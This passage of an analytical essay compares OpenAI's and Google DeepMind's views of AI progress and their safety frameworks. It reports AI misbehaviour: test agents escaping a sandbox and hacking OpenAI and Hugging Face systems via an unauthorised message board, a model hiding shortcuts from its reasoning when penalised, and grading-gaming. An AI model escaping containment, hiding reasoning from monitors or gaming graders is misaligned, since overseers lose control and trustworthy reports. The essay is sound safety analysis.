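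### What the loss figures add

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models as log-perplexity, another name for the same measure. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically assigned the correct next piece of code a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%, compared with about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

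Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But no one can tell in advance from the loss which abilities a model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

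Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the gains of that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, in 2026.

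It is unclear how much of that improvement came from AI speeding up research. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post, says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and solving the problem let it apply two years of human research at once, with computing power it hadn't been able to use before. If gw is right, loss fell rapidly mostly because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should slow once it has. Another year of figures would help decide between the two explanations. OpenAI also admits that its sample of test code is small.

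### The research intern

OpenAI announced its two goals and their target dates in autumn 2025, and in September 2026 it said it had met the first. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the company's measurements.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents that run at once. An hour of running time counts the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, so Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstates the figure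 by describing it as more than three days of research output for each human day.

The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that period.

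Success rates are better evidence because they measure whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. According to Huxiu, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, more than half of the successes between January and July needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction, but it also shows how much direction the system still needs.

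OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. An automated researcher would have to take over some of those choices, so faster coding and longer running times are weak evidence that OpenAI will meet its 2028 goal.

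### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was published in April and covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

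Three categories of ability meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
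| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating them or the discovery of useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

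In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

The self-improvement category follows most directly from the roadmap. OpenAI separated it from a broader category called "model autonomy" because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI was a distinct risk. Yet the High level requires only security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that only hacking ability clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment, and calls for the same safeguards when OpenAI internally uses a model with High self-improvement ability. That would make sense, because a model that assists every researcher has many opportunities to sabotage research. OpenAI's intern sounds close to the High level, but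 *Research acceleration* doesn't compare it with that threshold.

OpenAI also studies five abilities for which it has not set thresholds, including acting independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards. Under Version 2, OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. Mowshowitz criticises this change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a company should start tracking a risk long before it becomes severe.

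In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, the company announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it still used the existing thresholds to rate its model Astra in September.

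### A threshold that comes late

OpenAI would classify AI self-improvement as Critical if an AI agent did research at a superhuman level, or if a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, took a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace held for several months.

A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both signs come too late. Once a model does research better than the best humans, little time is left to act. The second sign takes even longer to confirm. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps straight to five times the 2024 rate and stays there, AI will have made 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress at the old rate before the threshold is crossed, which the post rounds to three years. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time per generation, so the company could go through six generations while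 it waited. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is lower, at double the normal rate.

In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) explains that acceleration in capabilities is inherently a lagging measure, because nobody can observe it until a model has the new abilities. Setting the red line at a lower multiple would reduce this delay but not remove it. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when models reach a time horizon of two months, as judged by an independent body. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This proposal replaces a measure of past acceleration with a measure of present ability, which testers could apply before the research speeds up. It would still need good tests with tasks that take people months.

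### Why OpenAI reads its models' reasoning

OpenAI has no reliable way to ensure that alignment training will work in new situations. Pachocki describes two main methods. The first rewards a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. The second builds on good examples in the data the model learns from. Later training on very hard goals can undermine the second method, because the model may learn to distort aligned-seeming reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki therefore thinks that checking whether alignment training has worked is, for now, arguably more important than the training itself.

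OpenAI's "primary bet" for this check is chain-of-thought monitoring, which follows from the company's theory of capability. If much of a model's ability comes from reasoning in writing, people can observe that ability by reading what the model writes. OpenAI rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, because a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat might stop writing it down and still carry it out. Without that punishment, the model gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought, and another AI can find it there.

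The theory also affected OpenAI's products. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. A secondary purpose was to stop others from using it to train their own models, and this commercial reason alone might have led OpenAI to hide it. The rule against supervising the reasoning during training is better evidence of the theory's influence, because it has no obvious commercial benefit.

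Pachocki now says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer keep the reasoning entirely separate from what it trains. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And as pretraining improves, they can do much more without writing out any reasoning.

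The last of these problems comes from OpenAI's roadmap. From 2023 to late 2025, the company's progress came mostly from reasoning and from training after pretraining, and monitors could read much of the reasoning. In 2026 pretraining improved again, which makes models smarter without producing reasoning that monitors can read. Further scaling is therefore likely to weaken OpenAI's check on its models, which relies on reading their reasoning.

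Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, but he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much monitoring can be trusted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' true abilities. The models got out and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and says the attack was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting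 several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

OpenAI was not monitoring the research model. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident isn't strong evidence against chain-of-thought monitoring, but it shows that OpenAI had used it too narrowly.

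The failure is more surprising because OpenAI had anticipated something like it. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. It set out safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but these agents were running in a test.

Pachocki also sees the incident as a failure of alignment training to carry over to a new situation. The agents kept to one boundary, not manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

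### What OpenAI paused

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions in August for a different reason. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

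OpenAI had also widened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, which suggests that the company isn't doing it only to appear careful.

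However, OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Some training that met the new requirements continued, and significant parts of the rest were waiting to move to more secure systems. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model within days. This is compatible with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI both writes those safeguards and decides whether they are good enough, so it largely controls how long a halt lasts.

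The computing power that Astra lost went mostly to other models. In the week after August 7, OpenAI's allocation of chips to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra, so the total for this work fell by about 2%.

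This was a reasonable response to a model that might be dangerous because it can hack. It would do much less against recursive self-improvement, because experiments on weaker models can also produce better training methods, which OpenAI could later use on Astra's successors. OpenAI recognises the problem and says discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up. The summer's restrictions show that the company will accept delays when a model nears its threshold for hacking, but not that it can slow its research as a whole.

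By November, OpenAI was listing containment during research as the first of its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, before those for internal use and release. Its roadmap suggests that much of the danger will arise during research. It is less clear how staffing has changed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this.

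The grades below are for version 2 of the framework, together with the safeguards that OpenAI announced in 2026.

| Risk | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Prepared for | Two thresholds, with safeguards before release |
| Hacking by users | Prepared for | Two thresholds, and stronger safeguards for Astra |
| Stolen weights | Prepared for | Security controls at the High level of every category |
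| Automated AI research | Prepared for | Two thresholds, but the lower one requires only security and the higher one comes late |
| Misaligned AI inside the company | Prepared for | Monitoring and alignment tests, though hacking ability is the only clear trigger in the framework |
| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Named only | OpenAI trains models not to exploit flaws in their rewards, but has no separate threshold |
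| Change after release | Absent | No category covers models that keep learning in use |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Absent | No category covers robots |

Most of the grades are what one would expect from a scaling lab. OpenAI's lack of preparation for models that change after release is harder to explain, because Pachocki regards continual learning as the goal. He expects models to learn from conversations while their weights stay fixed. That would avoid only some of the risks, so OpenAI still has reason to test for changes in behaviour.

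### Whether automated researchers can solve alignment

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also be an automated alignment researcher. Chain-of-thought monitoring and training with human feedback both developed alongside more capable models, so Pachocki expects further safety advances to come from general progress too. He doubts that anyone will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI behaves in new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He also writes that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI.

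Kahn calls this defensive argument circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. But the plan need not be circular. OpenAI could use a model it can already check to develop better ways of checking a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process with that one. At each stage, it would need to trust only the model it already had. The plan works as long as each model leaves OpenAI able to check the next, which requires the checks to improve at least as fast as the models' abilities.

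Pachocki's essay gives two reasons to expect the second outcome. First, he writes that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to measure. Researchers can use the loss to tell whether a pretraining method is better, but they have no comparable measure of whether a model will stay honest in untested situations. An automated researcher is therefore likely to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Second, chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker, so each new automated researcher may be harder to check than the last.

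Some alignment work doesn't require much trust in the AI doing it. If an AI finds a case in which another model misbehaves, people can rerun the case to check. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models also required little trust, because people had written the scoring rules. An argument that a new system is safe is much harder to verify. A misaligned AI researcher could leave a subtle flaw in the argument, and reviewers who could reliably find such flaws would need the AI much less.

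Testing the automated researcher beforehand is of limited help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the possibility of a model that takes catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. For example, a model that sabotages one task in a million has only about a 1% chance of doing so in 10,000 independent tests.

OpenAI can use AI for a good deal of alignment research now, but it would need much better evidence before relying on an automated researcher to judge whether its own successors are safe. OpenAI's framework does not require that evidence at the High level of self-improvement, when AI would already be assisting every researcher. The company acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely.

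## Google DeepMind: language models plus world models and missing ideas

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. He expects large language models to be part of general AI, but he thinks one or two big ideas are probably still missing. His candidates include continual learning, better memory and long-term planning. He also thinks world models, which represent physics, are essential.

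Hassabis therefore holds some version of all four ideas, so his theory predicts a longer list of preparations than Amodei's or Pachocki's. Google should prepare for misuse, theft and automated research, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It should also prepare for planners with flawed objectives, models that change after release, and robots that hurt people. If it prepares only for the first three, its safety work fits the language models it sells better than it fits Hassabis's theory.

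### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In a January 2026 interview (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*), Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models, such as Google's Gemini, would be a key component of general AI. These general-purpose models grew out of language models. He was unsure only whether they would be enough on their own. He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end and saw plenty of room to improve them with known methods. He said Google has enough researchers to pursue scaling and new ideas at the same time.

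Hassabis wants more from continual learning than Pachocki, who expects the weights to stay fixed. Google had just released its Personal Intelligence feature, which Hassabis described as "baby steps" toward an assistant that knows its user. He said that ideally what the assistant learns would change the model itself over time, but that nobody has worked out how to do this yet. DeepMind's game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, did learn continually in their narrow domains, but he concedes that games are much easier than the real world. He also wants models to remember as he thinks the brain does, by storing what is important and dropping the rest.

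Hassabis's example of a world model is Veo, Google's video generator. To produce a realistic scene of 10 or 20 seconds, Veo has to capture something about how liquids and objects behave. Realistic video is fairly weak evidence of this because, as Hassabis admits, a video can look right to people and still get the physics wrong. He wants to use such models for planning. A robot could simulate many courses of action from its current situation and find one that completes its task. Such planning also brings the danger of badly specified objectives.

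### From even odds by 2030 to two or three years

By Hassabis's demanding definition, a general AI must be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also requires physical intelligence, because people can control their bodies and robots are still far behind. In January he thought existing systems were nowhere near true invention.

That month he repeated at Davos his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of general AI by the end of the decade, and told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away, which would be 2031 to 2036. By August he was telling staff that it felt "close at hand", and in October he said it was two or three years away, which would be 2028 or 2029.

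The size of this change depends on which of Hassabis's January forecasts is the baseline. He cut the wait by roughly half or more compared with five to ten years, and moved by a year or two compared with even odds by 2030. Either way, he came closer to Amodei's forecast, and there is little sign that he did so by lowering his standard for general AI. In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on general AI directed by Hassabis, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and James Manyika, a Google president. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay still defines general AI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay concedes that today's systems fail at some basic tasks but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

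In the launch essay, the directors also say they are concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and the loss of control over future self-improving systems. An Anthropic or OpenAI leader could have written the same list. The institute's essays are not Google's official view, so Hassabis could have raised the risks of planners and of models that keep learning in this one if he considered them urgent.

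### The argument with Amodei at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei discussed self-improvement on stage in January, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei described the feedback loop he expects and thought models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He said the loop could take a few years to close because some parts, such as manufacturing chips and training models, would stay slow, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

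Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the result, whereas in chemistry or physics, checking a prediction may require an experiment. He also thought that models could solve existing problems but not yet come up with the right question or hypothesis, which he considers much harder. It was therefore unknown whether the loop could close without a human in it. He said that "you may need AGI itself" to close it in some domains, and that the speed of hardware could also hold it back because his definition of AGI includes robots.

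Amodei expects the loop to start first and then supply whatever abilities are missing, while Hassabis thinks the loop needs those abilities to start. If Hassabis is right, the abilities have to come from somewhere else.

But the missing ideas are mostly about software. An experiment on continual learning runs on computers and needs no chemistry laboratory, so it falls within the area where Hassabis said he could "definitely" see self-improvement working. A self-improvement loop confined to code and mathematics might therefore find the missing ideas. His better point is about choosing questions, because no automatic check can determine which idea is worth a month of computing. Anthropic's own test supports him, since its models seldom improved on a researcher's good decisions. The latest model tested was Claude Mythos Preview, and later models may do better.

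Hassabis and Amodei agreed more on how to respond than on timelines. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, though it would require coordination, and called for minimum international safety standards. He thinks the technical risks are very tractable if researchers have enough time and work together. Amodei said he wished Hassabis's timeline were true, but didn't believe companies could slow down while rivals in China were building the same technology.

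### How a view of the path becomes a safety plan

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that is unusually explicit about how a safety plan depends on beliefs about the path to general AI. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the paper, praises the company for writing down its plan and sharing it at all.

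Shah and colleagues divide the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes (where the AI causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Their plan deals with the first two. To prevent misuse, they would find dangerous abilities early and then restrict access, monitor use and secure the weights. To guard against misalignment, they would train the model well, with AI helping people to judge its work. They would also limit the damage if the training fails, by treating the model as a possible attacker inside the company.

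A company could instead look for a theory that guarantees safety, but Shah and colleagues doubt one would be ready in time. Their approach rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What the plan takes from it | Fit with Hassabis's theory | Fit with plain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, broadly understood, lead to powerful AI | Build safeguards that fit into present training | Partial | Good |
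| Nothing stops AI at the human level | Use AI to help supervise AI | Good | Good |
| Powerful AI could arrive by 2030 | Have safeguards that can go into use at short notice | Good | Good |
| Automated research could cause runaway progress | Let AI do some of the safety work | Partial | Good |
| Ability grows without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow | Test each generation and plan only a few steps ahead | Doubtful | Good |

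The last assumption is the most important. It allows for very fast progress in calendar time, but not for an enormous gain in ability from a small addition of computing power or research effort. If it holds, a company can learn from each model how to handle the next one. Shah and colleagues accept that a sudden leap from chatbots to AI that could replace all human labour would probably bring a major problem they had not foreseen.

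Plain scaling directly supports this assumption, because loss has fallen fairly smoothly as companies added computing power. Hassabis's theory gives some reason to doubt it. If today's models are only one idea short of general AI, discovering that idea could cause the kind of jump the plan can't handle. Google would have tested models that lacked the crucial ability, and it might learn little from the results about a model that had it.

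The assumption seems reasonable for scaling but risky for Hassabis's missing ideas. New ideas rarely work well at first, so an early version of continual learning would probably be clumsy, which might leave time to study it. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it took years of scaling to get from there to ChatGPT. But companies have far more computing power now and could try a promising idea at full scale within months.

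The plan also sets a lower target than Hassabis does, covering AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks but leaving out the bodily skill he requires. This makes sense for a safety plan, since a model could be very dangerous without physical skills. Still, a scaling lab could adopt the plan almost unchanged.

### Frontier Safety Framework 3.1

Google published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated April 17, sets out the current structure. Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the same kinds of threshold in October.

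The framework's "critical capability levels" mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which mark lower levels of ability that could lead to significant harm. Google also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level before the next full assessment.

There are three areas of misuse:

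- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The tracked level covers the same people and smaller attacks.
- Cyberattacks. The critical level is help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale.
- Harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

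Google added the manipulation threshold in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it grew out of the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Neither decision follows from a theory of general AI, since a larger language model and a model with a new kind of memory could both be persuasive.

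The fourth area combines AI research with misalignment. A model reaches the first critical level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly the same cost. This cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the cost of the human researchers. "Any team" is ambiguous. If automating one team is enough, a model could reach Google's threshold well before Anthropic's, which requires replacing all the company's research staff.

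A model reaches Google's tracked level for misalignment when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but finds this one notably vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The critique also criticises Google for not saying who can block a release.

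A more serious weakness is that the safeguards at the research thresholds apply to outside release and high-risk internal use but not to further development. A lab that fears a runaway loop should care most about development, because that is where the loop would occur. Google must also secure the weights or judge its existing security adequate, but it could keep training a model that fully automated its research. OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt development at that point until it had specified safeguards.

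The framework doesn't mention world models or continual learning, though Google says it considers a wide range of risks and will add areas as its research identifies them. Google has set a threshold for models that could fully automate its research, an ability that scaling might produce, even though no model could do this in April. It has set no threshold for continual learning, which Hassabis describes as missing from current models. Google could argue that there is nothing to test because nobody has yet built a general model that learns continually, but the same argument would apply to fully automated research.

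### A rule that waits for training to end

The framework does contain a rule for models that change. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough. To check this, the company compares versions after a run of post-training, the work that follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning.

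This works for today's models, which change in steps. But if Google released a model that updated its weights every day from conversations with users, its training would have no end to trigger the comparison. Google could count each daily update as a separate training run, but it would then need 365 comparisons a year, any of which could require a full assessment with threat scenarios and expert review.

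Google's definition of a model would widen the gap, because it treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A system that learned a great deal in use could therefore count as the same model for years and never qualify for a new model's assessment. If it also learned separately for each user, as Hassabis's personal assistant would, there would be millions of versions to compare.

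Under the rule, Google compares a new version with the last one that received a full assessment, not with the version just before it. This catches slow growth, provided someone makes the comparison. If performance on some task rose by 0.5% a day, nobody would notice the difference from one day to the next, but after 100 days performance would be 1.005^100 ≈ 1.65 times its original level.

The baseline measures only ability, though. A model that lost part of its safety training without becoming more capable would not meet the first condition, so the rule would not call for a new assessment. Google's monitoring after release might catch the change, as might its periodic reviews of models at the tracked level for misalignment. Those reviews are the part of the framework best suited to continual learning, because they aren't tied to the end of a training run and can cover a model's tendencies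 as well as its abilities. Google could extend them to every model that learns in use, with daily automated tests and a limit on how far the model may drift before people must reapprove it.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the hidden shortcuts

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a long report on its risks, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Outside testers examined the model for dangerous abilities in all three areas of misuse. Google also assessed it for specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. Dragan and Popa's summary, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

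The most informative result came from a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

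If the 26% increase accurately reflects how many more shortcuts the model took, the number of hidden shortcuts grew by a larger factor than their share of the total. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end, and hidden ones would rise from about 11 to about 46, roughly fourfold.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. OpenAI avoids judging its models' reasoning because it fears this effect, and Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

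Chain-of-thought monitoring is also one of the safeguards in Google's framework, but Google may have more trouble relying on it than OpenAI does, because a model with more control over what it writes in its reasoning has more opportunity to leave things out. Cheng points out that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, still had the most of any model in October. Nobody knew how much control it had when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet.

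All of this is good safety work for a reasoning language model. It has little to do with the missing ideas, except that specification gaming is an early form of the danger from planners. The grades below are for the Argon report and version 3.1 of the framework.

| Risk | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Prepared for | Two thresholds, with safeguards before release |
| Hacking by users | Prepared for | A threshold, outside tests and safeguards |
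| Harmful manipulation | Prepared for | A threshold with safeguards, though Google calls it exploratory |
| Stolen weights | Prepared for | A recommended level of security for every critical threshold |
| Automated AI research | Prepared for | Two thresholds, though development may continue past both |
| Misaligned AI inside the company | Prepared for | A vague threshold, with periodic assessments and monitoring |
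| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Named only | Google tests for specification gaming but has no threshold or safeguard specific to it |
| Change after release | Absent | The rule on updated versions does not cover models that learn in use |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Prepared for | Tests and safeguards for robots, outside the framework |

Google differs most from Anthropic and OpenAI in the last row. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a separate safety framework for robots that run on Gemini, with physical and operational safeguards, and Google DeepMind researchers have published a benchmark called ASIMOV that tests whether a robot's AI recognises dangerous situations. This work fits Hassabis's view that general AI includes physical skill, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Google builds robots and has to stop them from hurting people. Preparing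 for continual learning would be better evidence that Hassabis's theory shapes Google's safety work, because the theory gives Google a reason to prepare and its current products don't, but Google has not done so.

### Kavukcuoglu takes over

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind, so his theory may matter less to its safety work than it did. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), published by Google, contains the messages that told staff about the change. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, dates the announcement to August 5. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, became senior vice president of Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.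 He still advises on models and research and leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

Google was under pressure at the time. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and several leading researchers, including one of the heads of Gemini, had left for competitors. Pichai wrote that the company had to accelerate.

Any difference between Google's safety work before and after August is hard to attribute to the new leader, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day, according to Peers in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Version 3.1 of the framework therefore dates from a time when Hassabis presented the company's theory in public and Kavukcuoglu was largely in charge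 of its models. This may partly explain why the framework fits Gemini better than it fits what Hassabis says in interviews.

### Whether AI is speeding up Google's research

In the Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved. In a passage quoted by 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider, Google described AI agents as assistants that greatly raise efficiency. The agents wrote most of its production code and fixed bugs, but people had to review each change before submission.

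Others at Google sounded more excited that same week. According to 凤凰网, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the recursive self-improvement loop, and cited the Flash models that preceded Gemini 4 as evidence. Vihan Jain, who leads Gemini's work on self-improvement, wrote that his colleagues had begun requesting time on Argon instead of chips for post-training.

According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu went further in a November 29 interview with the Financial Times, calling self-improvement a major factor in the quality of recent models and the faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. He added that people would keep overseeing the self-improvement process. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents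 already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

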